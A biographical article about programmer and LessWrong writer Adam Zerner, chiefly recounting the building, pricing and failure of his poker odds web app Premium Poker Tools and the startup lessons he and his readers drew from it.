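# Adam Zerner: programmer, founder of Premium Poker Tools and LessWrong writer

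## What is Adam Zerner's background as a programmer?

Adam Zerner is a web developer who spent more than two years building and trying to sell Premium Poker Tools, a web application for studying poker. They have also written for many years under the name adamzerner on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning, decision-making and AI.

Nearly everything known about this career comes from Zerner's own posts and comments. Zerner is candid about failure in them, but wrote much of the story from memory, admits that parts are blurry, and gives few dates.

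### LessWrong and its vocabulary

LessWrong grew out of the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who wrote about one a day for two years. Many of them deal with common errors of thought. "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", for example, is about the mistake of believing the opposite of whatever a fool believes. If a foolish neighbor forecasts rain, that is no reason to leave the umbrella at home. Zerner read most of the Sequences in college and has reread them several times since. Posts on the forum now range from AI safety to small puzzles of daily life, such as Zerner's question about why a library ushers people out fifteen minutes before its stated closing time.

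Zerner explains many of their decisions in LessWrong's vocabulary, including the term Bayesian updating, which means changing one's confidence in a claim in proportion to the strength of new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain today is 20 percent, which is odds of one to four, and then sees dark clouds. If dark clouds appear on 80 percent of rainy mornings and 20 percent of dry ones, they are four times as likely on a rainy day, so the observer multiplies the odds by four and gets an even chance. If dark clouds appeared on half of dry mornings instead, they would be weaker evidence and would raise the estimate only to about 29 percent.

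The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In Zerner's example, a traveler who guesses that a trip to the airport will take 20 minutes, and who knows about the bias, might allow 45. A more systematic correction is the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past projects went rather than from the details of the present one. Instead of adding up the drive, the parking and the walk, the traveler asks how long the last ten trips took. The forecast still depends on choosing comparable trips, since ten trips on quiet Tuesdays are a poor guide to a holiday weekend.

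### Training and first jobs

Zerner's first serious project was a startup they worked on for about two years in college. By their account, it went nowhere. They do not give its name, product or dates.

Zerner also attended Fullstack Academy, a coding bootcamp. They mention it only in passing, in a comment recalling that the school had every student remap a key to Control and speed up the keyboard's repeat rate. Their longer account of these years leaves the bootcamp out, but it is a reasonable guess that they attended between college and their first job, because their early skills were mostly in JavaScript, which the school taught.

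Zerner's first job was as an entry-level web developer. Zerner says they were not good at it yet, and the employer fired them after about 11 months. They soon found a second job, but that employer fired them after 5 months. Zerner attributes both firings to wanting to stop at five o'clock to work on their own projects, clashing with authority figures, and programming slowly.

Zerner then moved to Las Vegas with about $85,000 in savings, planning to get better at programming, freelance for a while to save more, and start a company. If the company failed, they would freelance again and start another, until one succeeded. They wanted to use the money from a successful company to become financially independent and support good causes, and also thought of founding or investing in more startups. This plan allowed for several failures, as long as no single attempt took too many years.

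Zerner's startup posts don't specify the good causes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time, adamzerner wrote that they had once hoped to change the world through economic or political influence. They had since come to think that existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) was more important.

Zerner spent a year teaching themselves computer science as the first step of the plan. They learned a lot but felt they should have made more progress in that time. Meanwhile, their web skills had gone rusty, and Angular, the framework they knew for building interactive pages, was losing popularity to newer ones, React and Vue. To get back into practice, Zerner began a small project in Ruby, a language they admired for its readability. The project grew into Premium Poker Tools.

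### Work since the poker startup

When Zerner gave up on the poker business, they planned to take programming work and save for the next attempt. In later posts, they write about working as a web developer but do not name an employer. They put their freelance rate at about $100 an hour and say such work was not always available. Zerner has used this rate to question habits such as cooking dinner, since an hour of cooking costs them $100 in lost pay when freelance work is available.

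They also kept looking for a company to start, and at one point went through a long list of ideas and deleted all of it. Zerner described a later stage of the search in *Cohesion and business problems*, a LessWrong essay that probably dates from the spring of 2024. By then they wanted to run a "lifestyle business", one that supports its owner without pursuing rapid growth, and to run it alone. They already knew the model, having helped organize the Las Vegas meetup of Indie Hackers, a community of people who build small software companies, usually without outside investors. The advice they had gathered was to sell to businesses rather than consumers, charge customers directly rather than rely on advertising, aim for a price of hundreds or low thousands of dollars a month, and avoid sales that take too long to close.

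People also advise solo founders to solve one narrow problem, and Zerner got stuck on this. Zerner explained the difficulty using cohesion, a software concept that describes how well the pieces of code grouped in one module belong together. Functions that compute a circle's area and circumference make a cohesive module, but adding a function that sends a welcome email turns the module into a jumble.

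Zerner thought that a business's problems could be connected in the same way. A bike shop has to take payments, track its stock, keep accounts and decide what to sell at what price. When it sells a helmet, its stock falls, its revenue rises, and the owner learns something about which brand sells. Separate programs could in theory share this data, but a company selling only stock-tracking software would have to support the data format of every checkout system its customers use, and a checkout company that also sells a full suite has a motive to withhold the data. The owner would also have to shop for four programs. Zerner concluded that the owner of such a shop probably wants a single program for everything, which leaves little room for a one-person company selling a narrow tool.

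Some readers disagreed. One, who worked at the sales tax software company Anrok, argued that it handles tax better than the big billing systems because tax is all it does. The same reader gave the example of Plaid, which started with one product, for connecting other companies' software to bank accounts, and added more once it had customers. Another reader noted that all-in-one programs such as Salesforce need so much customization that some people customize them for a living. Zerner replied with the example of Bikedesk, an all-in-one program made only for bike shops, and guessed that it takes less setup than several separate tools.

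The most practical suggestion in the thread was that two popular programs that work poorly together present an opportunity, because a business might pay for software to connect them. Zerner still thought cohesion should count when choosing a narrow problem, but ended up unsure how often customers really insist on a full suite. That uncertainty seems right, since Zerner admitted to knowing little about bike shops, while the opposing examples came from companies with paying customers.

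Zerner seems to have found something to work on. In a LessWrong comment, they mention "my startup" and say they had realized they could take the journey into account as well as the destination. The comment dates from late 2024 at the earliest, because in it Zerner denies having had in mind DOGE, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting office. They do not name the company or describe a product. It is unknown whether the company is still running in 2026.

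### Public code

The account adamzerner on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, features six public projects. None has more than four stars, the site's form of bookmark, so few other programmers seem to have used the projects.

Some are learning exercises. One contains common algorithms and data structures written in JavaScript, along with specs, which are usually automated tests. Another is a miniature version of Angular, the framework Zerner worked with in early years as a developer. Programmers often rebuild a framework on a small scale to learn how it works.

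Other projects are about reading and thinking. Zerner summarized the essays of Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator and whose advice to founders shaped Zerner's idea of how a company should begin. The projects also include a tool for making YouTube videos skimmable and an application named Tango, which Zerner describes only as a tool to help people think.

The most developed project is RFUI, a component library, or set of ready-made interface parts such as buttons, for web pages. Zerner built it for Preact, a lightweight alternative to React. The project's visitors are told that they are welcome to use it, but that Zerner is the target audience and does not plan to support other users. The first version dates from about late 2023, and at least 20 small releases followed.

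Zerner's design principles for RFUI favor few choices and good documentation over customization. One is the "pit of success", a programming term for a design that makes the correct way to use a tool the easiest way. To support this, the library supplies tips and links to best practices. Another principle is to prefer solutions that give most of the benefit for a small part of the effort, even if users can customize less.

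Zerner's release instructions for RFUI include a step for updating a sibling project, rfui-react. A public RFUI package for React has its own website. The site lists no author, but its note to users closely matches Zerner's wording, so the package is very likely the same project. According to the note, the package is not yet "battle tested".

### Views on programming practice

Zerner says they care much less than other programmers about making web applications faster, and much more about code quality, roughly how easy the code is to understand and change. Zerner thinks extra speed rarely makes more than a trivial difference to the user.

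Zerner wonders whether this preference comes from their sympathy with Bayesian thinking. A Bayesian adjusts beliefs in small steps, while Zerner associates the alternative with scientific experiments and sees it as closer to a yes or a no. The connection may be that a programmer can time a page and see at once that it loads faster, whereas the benefits of tidy code arrive in small amounts that nobody measures. Someone used to counting weak evidence would then value tidiness more. This is a plausible explanation of Zerner's own taste but a poor argument against speed, since a Bayesian could look at how users react to slow pages and decide that speed matters a great deal.

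Zerner has not always followed the preference in practice. They once rewrote the poker application so that its calculations ran in the user's browser, because they found the wait for a distant server unacceptable. Perhaps that was one of the rare cases where the user would notice. Their taste for quality is clearer from the month or more they spent on user accounts and card payments for the same product, when a basic version might have taken about a week.

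Zerner stopped writing and maintaining end-to-end tests, which are automated scripts that click through an application as a user would and check that everything still works, because the tests took too much time. Zerner loved having them but found their testing framework, Nightwatch.js, slow and full of strange bugs. Elsewhere, Zerner calls good taste in technologies an important skill for programmers and adds that a little impatience helps, since it drives people away from bad tools.

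Zerner is also wary of hiding code behind extra layers. A well-made function has a name that tells the reader what it does, so they don't need to read the code inside. If they have to read that code to understand the program, Zerner regards the function as mere indirection that gives them one more place to look.

Zerner once suggested to a product designer that some things could be done more quickly, even if the result was a little worse for the user. The designer replied that a designer will always argue for whatever is best for the user. Zerner thought this was a poor comparison because it ignored what else could be done with the time. An error message beside each form field may be nicer than one general message, but the hours it takes to build could go into something else that users need.

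Zerner used to think that websites should usually leave out sound effects and animation because they are hard to do well and tend to seem tacky. After spending a day on the website of Josh W. Comeau, who teaches web development, Zerner decided that this had largely been a "cached thought", an opinion they had kept without re-examining it. Much of their programming knowledge comes from this kind of browsing. They read Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers, every day for ten years and felt guilty about the time it took, until they noticed how often other people didn't know things that Zerner had assumed everyone knew.

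## What was Premium Poker Tools, and why did it close?

Premium Poker Tools calculated odds for people studying poker. Zerner started it around the middle of 2017, worked on it for two years and three months, and then gave it up as a business. By then it had almost no paying customers, and he had come to think that even the leading program of its kind earned too little to make the business worth pursuing.

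### What poker study software calculates

In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five others. The dealer turns over three of the shared cards on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The best five-card hand wins the pot, unless all but one player fold, in which case the remaining player wins. Players have to bet before seeing all the cards, so they want to know how good a hand is likely to become.

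The usual measure is equity, the share of the pot a hand would win on average if the dealer dealt all the remaining shared cards. Zerner's *Finally going to start charging!* (2019), a post on the Indie Hackers site, gives the example of an ace and a five of the same suit against a pair of jacks, where the ace and five win about a third of the time. With two hands known before the flop, there are 1,712,304 ways to deal the five shared cards. A program can calculate equity by going through them all or by dealing a large random sample.

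A player can then compare equity with the price of calling. If an opponent bets $50 into a $100 pot, the player risks $50 to win $150, so a call breaks even if the player wins a quarter of the time.

Players can't see an opponent's cards, so they think about a range, the set of hands the opponent might hold in a given situation. Zerner's *A marketing strategy that hasn't worked. Yet* (2019) describes a player with a pair of jacks whose opponent bets all their chips. If the opponent would do this only with a pair of queens, kings or aces, or with ace-king, the jacks have about 35 percent equity, and Zerner recommends folding. If the opponent would also do it with any pair from eights to jacks, the equity rises to 51 percent, and Zerner would call.

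The first figure is easy to check roughly by hand. There are 18 ways to hold a higher pair, six for each of the three pairs, and 16 ways to hold ace-king. Jacks win a little under a fifth of the time against the higher pairs and about 56 percent of the time against ace-king. Weighting those win rates by the number of combinations gives about 36 percent.

Most programs let the user enter a range on a hand matrix, a 13-by-13 grid with a row and a column for each card rank from two to ace. The 13 pairs run down the diagonal, with the 78 suited hands, whose two cards share a suit, on one side and the 78 unsuited hands on the other. Together these are the 169 starting hands that TouchArcade's *PokerCruncher* lists among the features of one such program. The squares don't have equal weight, since a given pair can be held in six ways, a suited hand in four and an unsuited hand in twelve.

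Study software also shows how often a hand connects with the flop. One of Zerner's examples is how often a suited seven and six will flop a flush draw, meaning four cards of one suit with more cards to come. If both cards are hearts, the player needs exactly two hearts on the flop. The 50 unseen cards include 11 hearts and 39 others. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k cards from n, the chance is

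C(11,2) × 39 / C(50,3) = 2,145 / 19,600, or about 10.9 percent.

Anyone can do this sum on paper, but straight draws come in many more patterns, and studying a whole range means repeating the calculation for every hand in it.

### The rivals, and three versions of the program

Zerner took up poker as a hobby in Las Vegas, during their year studying computer science. Books, videos and forums kept recommending two programs, Flopzilla, which was more substantial and cost around $30, and Equilab, which was free. *The Top 3 Poker Tools Used by Online Pros in 2024*, a guide first published by the poker blog BlackRain79 in 2015, says Equilab has long been popular because it is simple, letting the user enter hands, shared cards or whole ranges and get the odds almost at once. Tools of this kind were already standard. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poker Software* (2015), the software list for a poker course,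 includes a calculator for comparing one range against another.

Flopzilla and Equilab both required Windows, and Zerner had a Mac. Zerner later decided to build a small version of the two programs as a practice project, for personal use.

Zerner wrote the first version in about two months, using Ruby on Rails, a framework that runs on a server. They then asked a distant acquaintance, a former professional player, whether it could become a real product. The player said that Flopzilla and Equilab were definitely better, but that a free alternative might have a chance. Zerner found this encouraging enough to continue.

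Zerner moved the simulations to the user's browser after putting the application online and finding that every simulation had to wait for a round trip to the server. They had not noticed the delay while testing on their own computer, where the data did not have to cross a network. Zerner used React for the rewrite, and told themselves that they needed to learn it anyway.

Soon afterward Zerner wanted to display a list of items, a basic task that Angular had made easy, and disliked the way React did it. After reading an article comparing Vue with the other frameworks, Zerner rewrote the program again, in Vue, when the project was about six months old. This second rewrite seems to have been mainly a matter of taste.

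For more than a year, Zerner kept expecting to need only another month or two, an example of the planning fallacy. They kept deciding to add a few more features, and say they never decided to spend a year on the project. They only gradually came to think that the program could beat Flopzilla and support a business.

Zerner also thought the risk was low. Even if the program never overtook Flopzilla, it worked on a Mac and could be free, so it should at least attract Mac users and people who didn't want to pay. This fallback was weaker than it looked, because both groups already had alternatives. Equilab served people who wanted something free, and Mac users could use PokerCruncher. One reviewer on Apple's App Store wrote that they had tried Flopzilla on a Mac through a program that runs Windows software, then switched to PokerCruncher, which runs on a Mac directly. They found PokerCruncher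 slightly less intuitive but were happy with it.

Zerner held off on a full public release during this period. They worried that a user would find a wrong number, say 68 percent where the right answer was 81, and that the program would get a bad reputation on the forums. They also expected that they could attract the same users a few months later, when the program was better.

### Praise, and a price

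Eventually Zerner made some small releases and announced them on Reddit. Several people there said the program was better than Flopzilla, and some said they would pay for it. One person donated $10, the first money Zerner had earned as an entrepreneur.

The high point came while Zerner was playing online poker in a taco shop and watching a YouTube video by Daniel Negreanu, one of the best-known poker players in the world. The hand matrix in the video came from Premium Poker Tools, which had only about 100 visitors a month at the time. Zerner reasoned that if a player of Negreanu's standing liked the program, a good number of other people must too. The video was good evidence that the program was useful to a serious player, but it couldn't show how many people would pay for it.

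In the summer of 2019, Out of Position's *The Poker Zoo, Ep. 22*, a podcast episode with Zerner as the guest, described the program as an expansion of the idea behind Flopzilla and Equilab and said it was in continuous development. Unlike its rivals, Zerner's program gave each simulation a link. A player could post the link on a forum, and other people could open it and change the assumptions.

On April 18, 2019, Zerner announced on Indie Hackers that they would soon start charging for Premium Poker Tools. They had compared advertising, donations, commissions from poker sites and paid listings for coaches, and settled on a subscription of $4.99 a month, which later posts round to $5. Competing programs charged a single fee of $25 to $100. Zerner thought that few people would pay $300 at once for a program like this, but that someone paying $5 a month might stay for five years and pay that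 much in total.

They chose the price mostly by feel. Zerner thought that anyone willing to pay $2.50 would probably pay $5, and that doubling the price would bring in more money as long as fewer than half the customers left. Ten dollars seemed high enough to make people hesitate. Zerner knew that founders are often told to charge more, but wasn't sure the advice applied to consumers.

*Finally going to start charging!* reports about 300 users a month, while Zerner's later accounts give 100 or 200 for the free period. The April figure of 300 is probably more accurate for that spring, since Zerner recorded it then.

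New users got a 14-day free trial. About one person a day signed up, and four became paying subscribers, bringing in a total of $20 a month. Three of the four knew Zerner. One was a friend who insisted on paying, another was a former study partner, and the third was an early user from Reddit who said he was subscribing only to show support.

### The partnerships

This did not worry Zerner much, because they expected most customers to come through affiliates, who promote a product in return for a share of the revenue from customers they bring in. At a 50 percent share, an affiliate would earn $2.50 a month for each subscriber. Several poker book authors and some people who made videos had expressed interest. Zerner is the only source for the talks that followed.

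The most promising talks were with Red Chip Poker, a training site with videos, a podcast and a forum. Zerner met one of its founders during the 2019 World Series of Poker and spoke with him for about three hours, then had a call with a second partner. Red Chip was interested in promoting the program but more interested in having Zerner build other tools, which the two sides might own together. The partners also raised the possibility of buying Premium Poker Tools for a fixed price and paying Zerner a salary and royalties for later work.

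Zerner turned down these broader offers because they preferred to work alone, already planned to build most of the tools Red Chip had suggested, and believed other affiliates could supply the publicity. That left the simpler plan of a link on Red Chip's site and a share of the revenue. Zerner put off the next conversation for a few weeks, partly to improve the program and partly in the hope that other affiliates would commit first and give Zerner a stronger bargaining position.

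When Zerner finally sent a written proposal, it offered Red Chip half the revenue at $5 a month. Red Chip declined, saying the income per user was too low to cover the fixed costs of a partnership. Zerner found this hard to understand because a low price could still bring in a lot of money with enough subscribers, but the two sides disagreed about how many people would subscribe. The second partner had said on the call that 1,000 users paying $50 each over time was realistic, which would have given Red Chip $25,000 in total. A company expecting that little had good reason to decline, though it would have accepted if it had expected 100,000 users. Zerner had said they were open to a higher price later, but wanted to try for a mass audience first.

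Meanwhile, a contact from the Indie Hackers meetup introduced Zerner to a former professional player who wanted software for short-deck poker. This variant is played without the twos, threes, fours and fives, leaving 36 cards, and a flush beats a full house. The smaller deck changes all the odds, so a suited seven and six, for example, flops a flush draw about 9.5 percent of the time instead of 10.9. No such software was publicly for sale, and the player thought high-stakes professionals might pay hundreds of dollars a month for it.

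Zerner adapted the program in two or three weeks. The player and two associates each agreed to pay $100 a month, and they also paid a $500 bonus. The $300 monthly total was fifteen times what the original program's four subscribers paid altogether. But instead of selling to a few rich players, the group now wanted to offer the tool free on a strategy website and earn commissions by sending visitors to an online poker room. Zerner decided to do this without them, and the talks ended. Zerner then offered one short-deck tool free and another for $150, but hardly anyone visited the page.

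Three other people with poker followings had seemed likely to become affiliates. One was too busy and not keen on promoting products. Another kept postponing. The third accepted a 50 percent share in return for two or three videos or articles a month, but six weeks later nothing had come of it. Zerner's advertising and direct sales brought in no paying customers either.

### The payment bug

Zerner then replaced the subscription with one-time payments of $25 for a basic plan and $75 for a premium one. While making the change, they found that signed-in customers couldn't reach the purchase page. A typo in the file that directs visitors to the right page made the site treat these customers as unauthorized.

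People had been reporting the problem through the site's chat window for more than a month, but Zerner hadn't seen the messages because the email alerts were not compatible with their mail provider. Zerner later estimated that four or five people had tried to pay. After fixing the typo, Zerner wrote to the roughly 100 people who had signed up for the trial and gained one paying customer.

The bug makes the sales record look only slightly worse, since five more customers at $25 would have brought in $125. The number of paying users is also uncertain. Zerner's posts mention four soon after charging began, two at the time of quitting, and "let's say three" in a later reflection. The counts may differ because some users canceled or because Zerner didn't always count friends.

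### How big was the market?

Zerner had long assumed that the market was large, partly because the poker subreddit had 100,000 subscribers and instructional videos could get a similar number of views. Zerner thought that people who spent their free time learning about poker would pay for a program that helped them win. On the call with Red Chip, Zerner suggested that 100,000 users might each bring in $200, but admits to having exaggerated a little to sell the idea.

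Other people in poker gave much lower numbers. The estimates compare as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Customers | Revenue per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerner | 100,000 | $200 | $20 million |
| Partner at Red Chip Poker | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Industry insider, on Flopzilla's sales | 1,000 to 10,000 | $25 to $35 | $25,000 to $350,000 |

The first two rows are guesses about what Premium Poker Tools could earn, while the third is a guess about everything Flopzilla had sold. None is based on published accounts. Still, Zerner's total is at least 57 times the insider's highest estimate of the market leader's total revenue. His figure also depends on the average customer paying $5 a month for 40 months.

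The short-deck group was skeptical of the original program too. They said millions of people play poker but very few study it, and those who do don't like spending money. They also thought equity calculators were becoming outdated because serious players were turning to "game theory optimal" play, a style that even a perfect opponent couldn't exploit. Zerner replied that most players at small and medium stakes didn't think that way, and that a small fraction of millions of players would be enough. A former professional player who read Zerner's posts recalled that many full-time players didn't own Flopzilla.

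Zerner had also discounted Red Chip's numbers because he thought players need study software, whereas they can learn from free videos instead of paying for a training site. Yet training has been a good business for some. Indie Hackers' *Jonathan Little of Poker Coaching* introduces a professional player who makes millions of dollars a year from his company. In *Down to Business*, Galfond (2024) calls his training site the simplest and most successful of the several businesses he has launched. So some poker players do pay to improve, as Zerner believed, but these players are paying for teaching, which is little evidence of demand for a calculator.

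### The decision to quit

Zerner at first shrugged off the insider's estimate of Flopzilla's sales. Over time they came to believe it, and concluded that they no longer had a business opportunity.

Zerner then considered two reasons to continue. One was the chance of a very large success, which they set at $10 million. At $25 per customer after marketing costs, that would take 400,000 customers, and since no company wins every potential customer, the market would have to contain about a million people. Zerner was willing to believe that it contained 50,000 people instead of the 10,000 that insiders had estimated, but not a million.

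The other reason was the chance of earning a few hundred thousand dollars, comparable to what Zerner could make as a programmer. They estimated that another 12 months of work would give them a 50 percent chance, which they called generous, of earning about $200,000. The expected value was therefore $100,000, which Zerner could earn in about six months of full-time freelancing at their rate of about $100 an hour, if enough work was available.

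Even $200,000 was optimistic. It was more than half the highest estimate of what Flopzilla had earned from all its sales, and Zerner's program would have had to win customers from Flopzilla, which players already knew. Zerner had many ideas for new features but thought they would only help the program take a larger share of a small market.

In April 2019, Zerner had enough savings for about two more years, so running out of money doesn't seem to have forced them to quit. They hesitated because they feared that another poker program would later make millions, and that a little more research would have shown them the market was there. They wrote out these worries one by one, still felt uneasy, and quit anyway. Judging by when the project started, they probably quit in the late summer or autumn of 2019, around the time of the LessWrong posts about it.

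Zerner planned to leave the site running and work on it in their spare time, partly because they wanted some of the unfinished tools for their own game. It is unclear whether the site is still online in 2026.

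## What did Zerner learn from the failure, and do the lessons hold?

Zerner wrote a series of LessWrong posts about Premium Poker Tools, asking readers for advice, and set out the main lessons in the third. Company founders and former poker players replied, and Zerner accepted some of their criticisms and disputed others.

The longest exchange was with a reader who mentioned writing a blog called Bloated MVP. That reader was Liron Shapira, who says in an IdeaMensch interview that the blog is his and that it draws on the same ideas as *The Lean Startup*, Eric Ries's book about testing business ideas with quick, cheap experiments. Shapira's profile on Wellfound, a startup jobs site, lists him as the founder of the companies Quixey and Relationship Hero.

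### Market size

Zerner had inferred demand from the audiences of poker forums and videos, and later thought a few hours of talking to people in the industry would have corrected the mistake.

One reader pointed out that this inference ignores conversion rates, since only some of an audience will click on a link, only some of those will sign up, and fewer still will pay. A founder should guess each percentage, multiply them, and see whether the result is plausible. About 100 people signed up for Zerner's free trial and four subscribed, a rate of about 4 percent. At that rate, the 100,000 customers he had hoped for would have required 2.5 million trials, 25 times the number of people subscribed to the poker subreddit. He couldn't have known the rate before launching, but even an optimistic guess of 20 percent would have meant 500,000 trials.

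As another check, a reader looked at poker book sales and reasoned that if the best-selling book had sold 100,000 copies in total, it might sell 10,000 a year and make less than $100,000 in annual profit. Zerner thought the profit per copy should be higher, since such books cost around $50, but agreed that this was a strong sign not to expect millions from software.

Shapira thought the whole market might be only 1,000 people, but said founders shouldn't worry too much about that and should instead find a few early users and try to grow by about 10 percent a month. He pointed out that Uber had outgrown the taxi market and that Peloton had sold exercise bikes to people who had never wanted one. Zerner replied that this makes sense only if there is a plausible way to enlarge the market. Shapira suggested that someone could make poker software so enjoyable that more people took up studying.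 Zerner agreed, but doubted that every product could enlarge its market. Shapira finally answered that founders can quickly find out whether a product has started growing, though nobody can be sure in advance how far it will grow.

Shapira's examples are all successes, so they can't show how often a small market grows into a large one. His growth target is also slow from a very low start. Four subscribers growing by 10 percent a month would become 13 after one year, 39 after two and about 1,200 after five, when they would be paying around $6,000 a month in total. The target is more useful as a warning, since Premium Poker Tools had no such growth. Before Zerner wrote any code, researching the market would have taken less work than building the product to test demand. Once he had something to release, early growth would have been the better test.

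### Whether players study

A reader who knew several poker professionals, authors and coaches doubted that most players study at all. The reader thought that the game depends on "optimistic idiots" and that even the few consistent winners profit mostly from spotting opponents' mistakes, which are hard to model in software. Players who do study have free programs, printed material and records of their own hands.

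Zerner answered by dividing players into three groups: millions of weak players, perhaps 100,000 who are somewhat serious, and a few thousand professionals. Zerner conceded wrongly assuming that the middle group regularly used software. Zerner had originally guessed that 10,000 of the subreddit's 100,000 subscribers were somewhat serious, then multiplied by five or ten to include people who weren't on the subreddit. Zerner now lowered the 10,000 to 100, which, with the same multiplier, reduces the estimate from 50,000 to 100,000 people to just 500 to 1,000. That may be an overcorrection, since the insider Zerner had consulted thought Flopzilla alone had 1,000 to 10,000 customers.

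Zerner disagreed that software is useless for exploiting mistakes. It can show, for example, which flops an opponent's likely hands will miss, and therefore when a bet will win the pot immediately. A bet of $50 into a $100 pot makes an immediate profit if the opponent folds more than a third of the time. This is a fair reply, although the software's answer is only as good as the user's guess about the opponent's hand.

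Zerner calculated that the software would pay for itself, and was more frustrated that players still wouldn't buy it. Zerner once went through the numbers with a high-stakes player who thought $100 a month was expensive, but the player was unmoved. Players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. If software adds a tenth of a big blind per 100 hands, someone who plays 10,000 hands a month gains ten big blinds, or $500 in a $25/$50 game.

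The calculation is much less favorable for the mass audience Zerner wanted. For a while Zerner couldn't get past online games with blinds of $0.05 and $0.10, where the same improvement is worth $1 a month, less than the $5 subscription. The subscription breaks even only at $0.25/$0.50, and someone who plays fewer hands needs even higher stakes. Many small-stakes players may have been sensible to decline to pay.

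A former professional added that a program takes players' time as well as their money. They could spend the same hour reading theory, discussing hands or taking a class, so the program has to be a better use of it than any of these. Zerner had also heard coaches complain that students who paid more than $100 an hour didn't do their homework. Another reader had seen the same thing among singing students and physiotherapy patients. Zerner called this laziness, but a founder has to plan for it whatever the cause.

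### Slow tests

A minimum viable product is the smallest thing a founder can build to test a business assumption. While building the program, Zerner knew they were neglecting the advice to start with one, but thought it didn't fit their case. They believed people would come once the program was about as good as Flopzilla, and that if an early version failed, it would show only that people didn't want that version.

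In the third post, Zerner argued that some hypotheses take years to test, as at the rocket company SpaceX, and that a founder should take these on only when the possible reward is large. The arithmetic supports the second claim. Two years and three months of full-time freelancing at Zerner's rate would have brought in about $450,000, if there had been enough work. If the startup had, say, a one-in-ten chance of success, the payoff would have to exceed $4.5 million to make up for the lost income.

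A reader, probably Shapira, disagreed with Zerner about SpaceX. SpaceX's goal was to settle Mars, but its minimum viable product was a rocket that could reach low Earth orbit, which it built after smaller tests such as firing an engine. Zerner objected that SpaceX still needed a long time before it had anything to sell. The reader answered that a minimum viable product is meant to test the most uncertain assumption. SpaceX was confident that customers wanted much cheaper launches but very unsure that it could build the rocket, so an engine test already served that purpose. Zerner asked again whether some products simply take a long time. The reader agreed that some do, but said that most founders who think their product is an exception are wrong.

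Zerner's situation was the reverse of SpaceX's. Flopzilla already existed, so nobody doubted that a programmer could build such a tool, but it was unclear whether players would switch to a new one and pay for it. A reader of the first post suggested finding one Flopzilla user and asking them to keep Flopzilla open and use Zerner's program only in the few situations where it did something better. Zerner said they had thought it was proven that customers existed, because hundreds of thousands of people seemed to use Flopzilla and similar programs. The reader replied that this was not the same as knowing one of those people by name and talking to them.

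Zerner was right that the failure of a poor early version can't prove a good one will fail. But Zerner didn't need a finished product to ask ten Flopzilla owners how often they opened it and what would make them switch. Two weeks of such work would have cost $8,000 in lost pay at Zerner's freelance rate. When Zerner finally tested the original hypothesis, it failed. Hardly anyone used the program, although it was free and people said they liked it more than Flopzilla.

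### Praise, promises and traction

Zerner had taken praise and promises from strangers, Reddit users and potential affiliates as strong evidence. Zerner concluded that this evidence was weaker than it had seemed, and that the lack of traction (measurable demand such as users, revenue or growth) should have counted for more.

In Bayesian terms, praise is weak evidence of success if failures receive it nearly as often as successes do. As an invented example, suppose a new program has a 20 percent chance of having a good market. Compliments like the ones Zerner received go to 90 percent of programs with a good market and 60 percent of programs without one, because praise is easy to give. A compliment is then only 1.5 times as likely when the market is good, so receiving one raises the chance of a good market from 20 to about 27 percent.

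Five such compliments would raise it to about 65 percent if they were independent, which is how a founder can become confident on weak evidence. But they usually aren't independent. Several friendly replies to one Reddit post come from similar people in the same mood, and may provide little more evidence than one.

Now suppose the program goes on sale and gets four subscribers. If that happens to 5 percent of programs with a good market and 60 percent of those without one, it is 12 times as likely without a good market. The estimated chance of a good market then falls from 27 percent to 3 percent, and even the inflated estimate of 65 percent falls to about 14 percent.

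Promises turned out to be weak evidence too. Zerner messaged 24 people who had praised the program on Reddit, some of whom had offered to pay for it, and got one reply. Shapira wasn't surprised, since people rarely answer a message about something they praised weeks or months earlier. Another founder described a week when about $100,000 in handshake deals fell through, after which the company closed. That founder now relied only on written agreements or strong relationships. Zerner had expected nearly everyone to honor a handshake and found this hard to accept emotionally, but thought the founder was probably right.

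A few years later Zerner returned to the subject in a quick take (a short, informal LessWrong post) about what they called "Bayesian traction". They wrote that investors look at users, growth and revenue, but that the emails, a message from someone asking how to donate, and Daniel Negreanu's use of the program in a video were also evidence. Zerner compared ignoring them to the scientific convention of dismissing a result unless chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. They considered whether founders are so biased that looking at such evidence does more harm than good, but preferred to correct for the bias. For example, a founder who rates the month's praise 4 out of 10 as a signal might lower that to 1.5.

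The later view is more favorable to soft evidence but doesn't contradict the earlier one. Zerner still says such evidence is usually weak, though they leave open that Negreanu's video was a stronger sign than the usual measures. The best reason to doubt that is how sales turned out, which the quick take doesn't mention. Biased founders will also find it difficult to mark evidence down, since they choose both the score and the discount. A safer correction would be to ask how many failed products received similar emails.

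### Finding customers

Besides seeking affiliates, Zerner tried paid advertising, YouTube, Twitter, a blog, poker forums, direct sales and meeting people in person. They also offered free coaching and study sessions. By their account none of it worked, though they give few results for each method.

Other attempts relied on users to spread the program. Zerner offered $20 for referrals. If every new subscriber came with that payment, it would have taken four months of subscription fees to earn back. Users could also advertise the program for free by sharing links to simulations, but with only a few hundred users a month, there were few people to post them. Making the program free didn't bring in a large audience either. Zerner came to think that copying a market leader and improving on it works only with a good plan for reaching customers, or if the new product is something like ten times better.

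Zerner had difficulty even finding people to try the program while he watched. One Reddit user accepted an offer of lunch and brought two friends who were only vaguely interested in poker. Zerner paid about $80 for the four lunches, the table was too crowded for laptops, and the test never took place.

In the exchange with Shapira, Zerner proposed a service that would let founders contact people who had volunteered to try new products. Shapira doubted it would add much to existing forums and suggested testing the idea by writing to 100 users of Product Hunt, a site for discovering new products. Zerner said they would have paid a couple of hundred dollars for this because they had found it so hard to reach users. Shapira thought that ten direct messages to people who had recently commented on a poker forum should produce at least one video interview. Zerner had sent a lot of messages, though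 probably not hundreds, and admitted that a fear of being "spammy" had held them back when people first responded to their Reddit posts.

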